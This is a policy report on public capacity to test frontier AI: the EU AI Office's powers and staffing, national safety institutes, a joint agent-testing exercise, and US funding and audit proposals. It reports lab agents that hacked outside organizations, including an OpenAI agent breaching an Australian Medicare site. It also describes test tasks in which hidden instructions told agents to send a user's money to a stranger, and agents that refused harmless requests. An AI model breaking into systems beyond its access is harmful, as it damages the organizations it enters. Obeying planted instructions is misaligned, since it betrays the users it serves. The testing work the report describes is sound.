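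In October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the same report. By late November, the Commission had also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

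All of this work falls under Article 91. There is no public sign that the office has forced a company to open a model for testing, ordered a corrective measure or imposed a fine under these rules. But enforcement is only four months old. When the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year.

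### Models that have not been released

The summer's incidents happened during the labs' own tests, and the AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. Lawyers told Euronews that the law therefore does not cover such tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times also described the Hugging Face break-in as a murky area for enforcement. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission maintains its existing rules are enough, while legal experts have questioned how far its powers extend.

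The exemption matters for evaluation as well as for accidents. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office can demand access to a model only after its release, so it could not get a safeguard repaired first. The Commission can keep a model off the market, which suggests that it sees some room to act earlier. But it would need evidence of a breach, which is hard to get without testing the model.

In October, Virkkunen urged companies to release their newest models only after they pass safety tests, according to a caption in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). This appeal suggests that the AI Office lacks a clear right to test models before release.

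The office still has some influence before a launch. A company that plans to sell in Europe has a reason to cooperate early, because the office could demand access to the model the day after release. That reason is weaker if the company uses its strongest model only internally or leaves Europe out of the launch.

### Staff

In the first half of 2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, more than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a lower figure for the unit in late July. The two counts may differ in date or in whom they include. Either way, the unit has at least about 20 technical staff.

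The office's total staff count is a poor guide to its testing capacity, because some of its six units promote European AI research and industry. The testers' unit and the one closest to it, regulation and compliance, together employed 71 people in July, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

| Date | Whole office | Staff closest to model oversight |
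|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | About 85 | About 30 implementing the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not stated |
| First half of 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the safety unit |
| July 2026 | Not stated | 71 in the safety and compliance units |
| After the 2027 hiring, if nobody leaves | About 180 | About 111 in the two units |

The earliest figures come from an op-ed by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, who called the office "massively understaffed". The last row adds the 40 or so posts the Commission expects to become available in the two units during 2027. Forkast puts the new total at about 165, apparently by adding the 40 to the older count of 125.

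The new posts are for contract agents, who work for the Commission on fixed terms. The posts include technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so the number of new testers will be well below 40. EU staff rules generally limit such contracts in the Commission to six years in total. That is long enough for staff to become useful, but those who want to stay longer need another route, usually a competition for a permanent post.

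Senior jobs have been hard to fill. In autumn 2025 the safety unit still had no head, and the office had no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had been appointed by late July 2026, up to 19 months later.

### Steady money, slow hiring

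The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and the member states and Parliament agree on a budget each year within the plan's limits. If they miss the deadline, the Commission can generally spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. This resembles an American continuing resolution, but the EU doesn't shut its offices down when lawmakers disagree. The current plan runs from 2021 through 2027, so the AI Office's managers have only about a year of certainty left before the next one starts.

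The amount is less clear than the timetable. Transformer cites an estimate of €46.5 million ($55 million) from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, but doesn't give the period it covers. Even as an annual budget, that would be less than the UK institute's for 2025–26. The estimate may not include the salaries of permanent officials, which the Commission normally pays from its administrative budget.

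The office has struggled most with hiring. It can employ only EU citizens, and it faces political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Selection takes months, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while they waited. Recent advertisements offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low EU rates. This pay is far below lab salaries and below the UK institute's maximum. The office attracted specialists from Google and the UK institute, but at least two of its staff moved to the UK institute in 2025. The UK institute had about 250 people in August of that year, around 90 of them technical.

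Applications for the 2027 hiring round closed on September 8, 2026, according to Forkast, so the new staff could start about four to 15 months later. By then, at the rate METR measured, the length of task that AI models can complete would have doubled between one and four times.

Unlike the US center, the AI Office more often loses candidates because it hires slowly than because it lacks money. A larger budget would help little unless the EU also changed its recruitment rules.

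### Buying help from contractors

The office planned from the start to buy some of its technical work. In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth €9 million, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Bids were due that August, and the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

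Five of the tender's six lots covered particular dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and risks to society such as the erosion of democracy. The sixth was for software to run evaluations of agents. According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notice, the contractors' main tasks would include holding workshops with the office to work out how each kind of harm could happen and which test results should cause concern, and building tests that only the Commission can use.

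Splitting the tender's €9 million evenly would give each lot €1.5 million, or about $1.8 million. The UK institute's Zero Energy cyber range probably cost around $570,000 in staff time, so the hacking lot could pay for about three such ranges and nothing else. The Commission wrote the tender almost a year before Mythos Preview showed how quickly hacking ability was improving, so the budget may already be too small to keep the tests difficult.

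Contractors can also bring conflicts of interest. When the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it has to consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Companies can object to an expert they consider unsuitable. These rules are sensible, but the most experienced testers have often worked for labs, as Irregular has for OpenAI. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

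### The scientific panel

The European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts on June 1, 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities, and all must be independent of AI providers. They don't have to be EU citizens, although 80 percent must come from the EU or the four countries of the European Free Trade Association. The panel therefore gives the office some access to people it couldn't employ.

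The panel can also push the office to act. If a simple majority of members approves a "qualified alert" about a model, the Commission can use it as grounds to demand documents, evaluate the model or request corrective measures. The panel can ask a company for information only if at least a third of its members agree, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. With 60 members voting, an alert needs 31 votes and a request needs 20. On October 9 the panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents and models becoming harder to monitor.

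The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations without a separate selection process, but the members have other jobs. If each of the 60 gave one day a month, the panel would add about as much labor as three full-time employees, and national authorities can call on it too. The panel seems better suited to deciding which models to test and whether a company's explanation is plausible than to running hundreds of attempts on a cyber range.

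### Can legal power make up for a small staff?

The best argument that the European AI Office can keep pace is that the law requires companies to test their own models, document the results and report serious incidents, so the office can audit that work instead of doing it all itself. Few regulators inspect everything they regulate. The access rules may also save money. The office can test a model on the company's own infrastructure and insist on a fast enough connection, so it wouldn't need to buy and secure its own chips for every evaluation.

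Large fines can also make a small inspectorate effective. Suppose a company would face a €1 billion fine for hiding a dangerous result, and the office had a 5 percent chance of discovering it. The expected cost of hiding the result would be €50 million, probably more than honest testing would cost. But if the office couldn't recognize a misleading report, the expected fine would be close to zero, whatever maximum the law allowed.

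Recognizing an inadequate evaluation takes skilled people. A lab might truthfully report that its model failed a hacking test after giving it only 2 million tokens for tasks that need 50 million. A lawyer could confirm that the lab had filed the right document, but only someone who had run such tests would be likely to question the token budget. The Commission also needs specialists to draft the order for access, which has to specify the technical means, the components and the deadline. A company will probably provide little that the order leaves out.

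If 25 technical staff at the AI Office tested models at the same rate per person as the UK institute's staff, they could test about three a year. The comparison is rough because the British staff also do research, though the European staff also have to review company documents. The Digital Omnibus added to the office's workload by making it responsible for AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as a lab's own chatbot.

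Critics have long called for a much bigger office. Voss wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The safety and compliance units would have only about 111 after the planned hiring. In autumn 2026, after the hacking incidents, Voss said enforcement was still "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI.

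In November, Pour Demain and two other groups argued in a letter to EU leaders that the law's most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those claims. Uuk reported that they asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines.

Before the Commission gained its powers, it replied to Parliament by citing the technical backgrounds of its safety staff. It also said the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos Preview, supported the department that runs the office. Virkkunen stressed that from August, companies would have to provide information "and, where necessary, access to models". The Commission has since appointed the scientific panel and advertised the new posts.

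This is a fair answer to the charge that Brussels has no expertise, but it doesn't show how many models the office could test in a year or how quickly. The critics' totals aren't based on a published workload either. Judging by the numbers, the office could investigate one or two companies seriously but would struggle to examine every leading model as it came out.

Political caution could keep the office from using its powers even if it had enough staff. According to the New York Times, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided by late September whether to step up regulation. They worried about the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries didn't follow.

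## Smaller national institutes and shared testing

Most other public evaluators have neither the UK institute's money nor the EU's legal powers. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes similar to Britain's, according to The Star, and South Korea has one too. None of them had early access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, as the UK institute did.

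The table compares three of them, using about 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar and 70 to the Australian.

| Institute | Budget | Average per year | Part in testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | $7 million | Joint tests with other countries |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | $5 million | Joint tests with other countries |
| Singapore | About A$11 million a year | $8 million | Led joint tests of languages and AI agents |

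The Canadian figure comes from the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), and the Australian figure comes from a Senate hearing. Singapore's figure is less certain because it comes from *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* by Weatherall (2026), an Australian law professor, rather than from Singapore's government.

The three institutes together have about $20 million a year, a quarter of the UK institute's planned £60 million. None could afford to test every leading model in depth. The Institute for Progress's American estimate is $456,000 per employee. At that rate, Australia's average annual budget would support 11 people. A single cyber range like Zero Energy, which costs about $570,000 in staff time, would use more than a tenth of that budget.

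### Canada's five-year budget

Canada's institute has had multi-year funding, which the US center lacks. The federal budget of April 2024 included the money, and the institute opened that November inside the innovation department. It is also called CAISI, but it is separate from the American body that used the same name.

More than half of the institute's C$50 million seems to be for outside research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which also runs the country's national AI strategy, manages a C$27 million research program. The program's co-directors planned to start with current and emerging risks rather than AI's possible threat to humanity's survival, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). If the C$27 million is part of the C$50 million, the institute has about C$4.6 million ($3.3 million) a year for everything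 else. That would cover about seven people at the American rate.

The program has also been slow to award its research money. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that it awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, less than half of the C$5.4 million a year that an even split over five years would provide. This isn't necessarily a problem, since a new grant program needs time to choose projects, but it suggests that a secure budget doesn't produce research right away. Canada also agreed in July 2025 to invest in alignment research jointly with the UK (Government of Canada, 2025).

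Testing is part of the Canadian institute's job, but a senior official told The Logic that, at the launch, officials were still deciding which risks to test for and whether to ask for models before release. The institute's clearest contribution so far is to the joint tests, in which Canadian researchers studied how AI agents behave in Farsi. Five years of funding has given Canada a research program and a small testing role, but not independent testing of each new frontier model.

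### Australia's new institute and planned regulator

Australia announced its institute in November 2025. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, said it would assess AI's risks "dynamically over time", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), which houses the institute. Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had led AI work for the Royal Australian Air Force, became its head in 2026.

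Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that the institute's first-year budget was A$3.5 million ($2.5 million). That leaves about A$8.8 million a year for the other three years. Weatherall gives a slightly lower four-year total of A$29.4 million. Before any testing, staff had to agree on a scope and a budget, recruit specialists, buy computer systems and deal with security risks, according to internal plans that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law.

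Australia's AI Safety Institute says it will test new models, advise regulators and help shape international rules. It has in-house specialists and can draw on the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and CSIRO, its national science agency. By July 2026 it was working with the nonprofit Gradient Institute to study how groups of AI agents interact, and with CSIRO on alignment. It has memorandums of understanding with frontier labs, but it doesn't name the labs or say whether they provide unreleased models.

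A security breach soon showed that the government could learn little from labs that didn't volunteer information. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). In between, an assistant minister described the new institute as "a national testing capability".

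On November 10 the government proposed a separate AI safety regulator that would work with the institute. Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and have independent evaluators test their models, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The regulator could impose "significant" penalties, though the government had not yet set them.

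This plan would give legal powers to one body and leave the institute as a technical adviser. Checking other people's evaluations would take fewer staff than running them, as at the European AI Office, but the institute's budget predates the plan. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an article in Pearls and Irritations, argues for up to A$100 million a year, more than 13 times the current annual average. Ayres has defended the existing funding as "substantial investment" and expects the institute to grow stronger over time.

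### How the network shares the work

Smaller institutes can do more by dividing a test among themselves. Ten members do this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China and India are not members. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide, according to the AI Security Institute.

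The first joint exercise took place in San Francisco in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. They tested two models, both with downloadable weights, in ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes counted 6,000 newly translated prompts, more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 hacking tasks for agents.

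The third exercise, whose results the members published at a meeting in Vancouver, concerned agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered hacking. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, list 70 contributors and describe who did what:

| Participant | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the fraud and leaks tests, ran the models, analyzed Hindi |
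| UK | Led the hacking tests |
| EU | Ran hacking tests |
| Australia | Ran hacking tests, checked Singapore's grading of the English results |
| Canada | Analyzed Farsi, helped analyze the hacking results |
| France | Contributed fraud tasks, analyzed French, tried different grading instructions |
| Japan | Analyzed Japanese, checked the English grading |
| Kenya | Wrote new fraud tasks, helped analyze the hacking results |
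| South Korea | Analyzed Korean, checked the English grading, tested models of different sizes |

The US center belongs to the network but was not among the nine participants in the third exercise. However, the testers used software that the center had written for one set of hacking tasks.

### What the agent tests found

For the fraud and leaks tests, the team prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless but the agent came across a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were ambiguous and carried a risk that a careful agent should notice, such as a request to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

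A large closed model passed an average of 46 percent of the tasks across the nine languages, and a smaller model with downloadable weights passed 23 percent. The best results in the earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversations, were about 99 percent. The models and topics differed, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the results suggest that a model that refuses a bad request in a chat may still carry one out when it has tools.

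The pass rates reflect more than dangerous behavior, because an agent could also fail an ambiguous task by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of harmless tasks. A 46 percent pass rate therefore doesn't mean that a model behaved dangerously in all of the other 54 percent of cases.

The smaller model did 8 percentage points better on the leaks tasks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that the model was probably just worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and predicted that models would become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. An evaluator without Farsi speakers might have reported that the model was safer in Farsi.

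Seah and colleagues also tested whether other language models could grade the agents. One model's grades differed from people's on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41 percent. The models were usually too lenient, and they often did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automated grading is one of the main ways a small institute can save staff time, but it works least well in some of the languages that most need low-cost testing.

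In the hacking tests, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two models with downloadable weights on 119 tasks from two public sets, ten times each. The choice of task set affected success far more than changes to the prompts or tools did. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes.

That last finding was correct for those models but not for newer ones. The UK institute later found that ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Seah and colleagues had warned that more capable models might need a higher limit, and recommended checking each time. Shared methods, like shared tests, therefore need frequent updates.

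### Why the results were hard to compare

Translation caused many of the problems. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the agent's software tool, the agent couldn't find the person, and the test recorded a failure unrelated to safety. Some institutes also adapted tasks to local life, which made them more realistic but less alike across languages. The Hindi version, for instance, replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money.

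Graders also disagreed about what counted as safe. They had to decide whether an agent should unblock a website, or send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. In doubtful cases, some graders chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked the case as impossible to judge.

The Canadian team gives the larger model's English pass rate as 57 percent, while the French team gives it as 60 percent. The report doesn't explain the difference, but the teams may have counted differently. If 89 of the 156 tasks were passes, the rate would be 57 percent, and leaving out eight tasks that graders couldn't judge would raise it to 60 percent.

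Small samples made other gaps unreliable. Each model attempted the fraud and leaks tasks only once per language. With 156 tasks, chance can move a pass rate near 50 percent by 8 points in either direction, which is as large as many of the differences between languages.

The hacking tests had ten attempts per task, but faults in the simulated computers, such as missing files, affected 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the models failed. The write-up's summary also contradicts its detailed analysis about which of the two models did worse at higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random.

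The exercise's stated purpose was to improve testing methods rather than to rank models, so these problems don't mean it failed. But nine evaluators with a common plan struggled to produce comparable numbers, which makes it risky to compare results that countries produced separately.

### What pooling can and cannot replace

The strongest case for pooling is that it gives each institute access to skills it lacks. The UK institute has far more money than Kenya's, but it would have had trouble writing realistic tests of Kenyan payment fraud. Specialization also prevents duplication. If each of the ten members built its own cyber range like Zero Energy, they would spend about $5.7 million in total on staff time, ten times the cost of one shared range. The savings would be smaller in practice, because members would have to agree on the design and a shared range would become too easy just as quickly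 as separate ones.

Pooling works particularly well for models with downloadable weights, because every member can run them. It can't give members access to closed models before release. Labs have reason to limit that access to one or two evaluators, because each new tester takes up staff time and increases the risk of a leak. An institute without early access can still improve the testing methods, but it has to rely on someone else to apply them before release, while the lab can still fix a problem.

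Evaluators also keep their most sensitive tests private, which limits what members can share. The third exercise used mostly public tasks and avoided biological weapons. Seah and colleagues identified the models by letter rather than name, so a bank or hospital couldn't use the results to decide which product to avoid.

A country that relies on a larger evaluator also depends on that evaluator's government. The Trump administration reportedly asked labs to keep unreleased models from Britain and then dropped the request, which had threatened the British findings that other countries use. Canada and Australia had no part in making or dropping the request. A change of policy in London could threaten those findings too.

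If a larger partner withdraws, members can still use published software, translated tasks and lessons about grading. They can also work together directly. In October 2026 Japan and South Korea held their first joint technical workshop. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that 30 people took part over two days. The Korean team presented its work on attacking models that handle both images and text. Two institutes can develop such methods without help from Washington or London, but they would still need the lab's permission to use them on an unreleased American model.

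## Proposals for steadier funding and more outside testing

The Commerce Department could raise the US center's budget without waiting for a new law. The Institute for Progress points to the account that funds NIST's laboratories, which receives about $1.1 billion a year. Managers can redirect roughly 70 percent of it. Raising the center's budget from $15 million to the think tank's figure of $84 million would use about 9 percent of that flexible money, or 14 percent if Congress adopted the House committee's $725.4 million for laboratory programs. NIST would have to take the money from its other laboratories and get around the $10 million cap that lawmakers set for 2026.

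The department also has a Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It pays for one-time investments, so it could cover secure computers but not permanent staff. Other agencies could buy tests from the center under the Economy Act. Those agencies would then choose which models to have tested, and the center's income would depend on their budgets. All of these options would keep the results inside the executive branch, and a new commerce secretary could reverse any of them.

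### A foundation for private donations

The EPIC Act would create a nonprofit foundation to supplement NIST's funding and help it work with companies and universities, according to FedScoop. The Institute for Progress suggests that donors could pay for large fellowship programs and industry partnerships, which NIST isn't well suited to run by itself. The center would still choose which models to test, and the administration could still withhold the results.

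Fellowships might ease the center's hiring problem, but only partly. Federal law generally bars outsiders from adding to a government employee's salary, so the foundation would probably have to employ the fellows itself.

Donors can also influence research when their money passes through a foundation. Alcohol companies agreed to pay for most of a $100 million study of moderate drinking through the foundation that supports the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH canceled the study in 2018, after its advisers found that NIH staff had courted the industry and that the study's design favored finding moderate drinking healthy. An AI lab that paid for tests of its own models through a NIST foundation would create a similar conflict of interest.

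Congress could bar labs from funding evaluations and leave that to philanthropists. The cybersecurity group CSC 2.0, in an endorsement on the House Science Committee Democrats' *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* page, welcomes the bill for improving access to philanthropic money. But philanthropists change their priorities too, and the Institute for Progress says the center would still need appropriations for its core work. Foundations are a reasonable source of money for a fellowship that can end after three years, but a poor one for the salaries of the people who maintain the tests.

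The bill has made little progress. A bipartisan group of senators introduced it on April 1, 2025, after an earlier version failed to pass in the previous Congress, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senator Coons, colleagues introduce bipartisan, bicameral bill to create foundation* (2025). It was introduced in the House the same day, and in May 2026, AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* page listed no further action there.

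### Fees, and the example of drug reviews

Congress could instead make labs pay for public testing. A June 2026 draft bill combines $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029 with authority to charge fees, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992. Fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of its work on human drugs, and the fee for an application with clinical data is more than $4 million. The company pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't choose its reviewers.

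After the fees began, the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers, but it also accepted deadlines in return, so the money may not explain the whole improvement.

The evidence on whether the fees harmed safety is mixed. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in the New England Journal of Medicine, found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. In *Industry funding of the FDA* (2005), Berndt and colleagues found that the share of drugs companies withdrew for safety reasons did not change significantly after the fees began. If the fees did harm safety, rushed decisions seem a more likely cause than favors to the companies that paid.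 An AI evaluator would also be tempted to rush, with deadlines of weeks instead of months.

Industry influences the FDA's goals more directly. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its deadlines and other commitments with drug companies. Patients and the public can comment, but the companies know the agency can't easily do without their money. The US center would be in a weaker position, because it would be bargaining with about five labs instead of hundreds of drug companies.

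An $84 million budget split equally among the five labs that have agreements with the center would cost each of them $16.8 million a year, which they could easily afford. But if one of them dropped out, the center would lose a fifth of its income, so the fee would have to be compulsory for every frontier developer, including those that decline testing. The center would have less leverage to collect it than the FDA has over drug companies, which need the agency's approval to sell a new drug, because American labs can release a model without the center's approval.

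An annual fee would also be steadier than a charge for each model. Under a per-model charge, a lab could avoid paying by calling its next release an update, and the center would earn more from many quick tests than from a few thorough ones. The FDA now collects most of its drug fees as annual charges.

Even fee money isn't fully protected from Congress. The FDA can spend fees only as appropriations laws allow, and Congress has to maintain a minimum level of ordinary funding too. During the 2025 shutdown, the FDA kept reviewing drugs with leftover fees but couldn't accept new applications that required payment. An AI evaluator with the same arrangement could finish tests it had started but might have to turn away new models submitted during a shutdown.

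### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a September memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse so that labs could pay for tests without choosing who runs them. The clearinghouse would set minimum standards for private auditors, accredit those that met them and assign one to each audit. Labs that opted in would pay fees to support the system, including money to help new auditing firms get started.

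There is good evidence that assigning auditors can make them more honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

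The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone would achieve. Rechecking AI tests would also be harder. A technician can measure a chimney's smoke again the next day, but repeating a long test of an AI agent takes skilled staff and the lab's continued cooperation.

The plan's main weakness is that participation would be voluntary. A lab that expected an embarrassing result could stay out, and one that got a bad audit could leave and stop paying its fee. Congress could fix this by making participation compulsory, as it did for public companies after the Enron accounting scandal. Those companies must have their accounts audited and help fund a board that oversees the auditors, although each company still picks its own auditor. Steady income doesn't guarantee such a board's survival, since in 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished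 this one.

In the memo, Garcia and Siegel Singh justify relying on private auditors by arguing that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. One of those decisions, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to fire commissioners of agencies that Congress had tried to shield from politics. Private auditors would be less exposed to White House pressure than the US center is. The clearinghouse would still be a federal body, however, and an administration that wanted gentle audits could pressure it to accredit lenient firms. That would take longer and be harder to hide than telling one small center not to publish.

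The clearinghouse would be well placed to see the audits it assigned. Congress would still have to decide how much the public could see.

### Private auditors under the White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to outside audits on looser terms, in an accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed on dates in December.

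By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, before any testing has been done. The dated commitments don't include publishing the results.

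Each company hires its own auditor, so it can replace one it finds too strict. An auditor that wants to keep its clients has a reason to phrase its criticism gently, especially with only six of them. The company can also limit what the auditor sees. In September, two weeks before the accord, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), called for compulsory, independent audits.

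The best argument for the accord is its speed. The companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, while a law could take years. Even a friendly auditor may notice something a lab's own staff missed, and the contracts could help more firms learn to test frontier models. The White House was also considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, a company can withdraw, and a later administration may not care whether companies keep their commitments.

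### Nonprofit testers

Nonprofits can avoid some of these conflicts by refusing labs' money. METR already does this for its evaluations, so a lab can't threaten to withhold payment after an unwelcome result, though it can still refuse METR access to its next model.

Funding evaluators without the labs' money is expensive. At METR's lowest advertised research salary of $250,000, 30 researchers would cost $7.5 million a year before benefits, computing and support staff. That is three-quarters of the US center's annual appropriation. A nonprofit that pays lab-level salaries from donations has to keep persuading donors to renew their gifts, so its budget may be no steadier than a government evaluator's. If its donors care mainly about one danger, such as AI escaping human control, it may also do less work on others.

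Compulsory audits would increase demand for these organizations' work without necessarily funding it. A nonprofit that declined company fees would need government money, a clearinghouse or more donations to take on regular audits. One that accepted fees would grow faster, but its findings could lose some credibility. Paying evaluators from a common fund, at rates the lab couldn't negotiate, would help with both problems.

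### Three bills with different testers

Members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI by December 4, 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to organize evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ most in who would do the testing.

| Bill | Who tests | Government's power over a model | Sponsors | Status |
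|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Not law; Obernolte, who co-led the July version, hasn't formally joined |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Must approve an advanced model before release | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Introduced, not law |
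| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside labs | Sets safety standards and can block release | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Discussion draft released December 2 |

The July version of FRONTIER gives more detail on how private verification could work. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). FAI, which supports the bill, says a licensed verifier would assess whether a very large developer's safety plan was good enough, and a separate auditor would certify that the company was following it. Assessing the plan separately is useful because a company could fully comply with an inadequate one.

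That version also tried to limit conflicts of interest. PolicyRisk says it had rules for the verifiers, and *Congress moves at tech pace* says it required the GAO to report every year on whether the audit industry was still independent of the labs. But companies would choose their own auditors, so even though licensing would exclude unqualified firms, a company could still look for the most lenient licensed one.

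Relying on private testers could also leave the government unable to tell a good test from a bad one. Supporters of private testing reply that the government has no finished set of tests for the center to run. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that Congress shouldn't simply fund the center because "the tests don't exist yet," and that competing private firms would develop them faster.

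Many of the tests that matter don't exist, but the UK institute built Zero Energy with a contractor's help and kept control of the work. Someone in government also has to write the licensing standards and decide when a verifier has failed. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the July bill neglected this.

MONITOR would give the government the most control over releases. A lab would need permission to release a model, so it couldn't withhold the model from testers and still release it. But a small regulator could delay every release or approve models it hadn't examined properly, and an administration could use licenses to reward friendly companies. Clear standards and a right of appeal would reduce the risk of favoritism, though a court case could last longer than a model's commercial life.

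Of the three proposals, only SAFE would have government staff do the testing. They would examine models before a lab used them internally as well as before release. Anthropic saw Mythos Preview's most worrying behavior during early internal use, which the EU's powers may not cover. Evaluators inside a lab could also see its usage records and ask an engineer to explain an odd result the same day.

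People who work beside a company's engineers for years may start to see problems the company's way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long stationed inspectors at power plants, deals with this by moving them to a new site after a fixed period. The US center, at its present size, would struggle to copy that system. Stationing two evaluators at each of the five labs with agreements would take ten of its 20 to 30 employees, and the center would have to replace them every few years.

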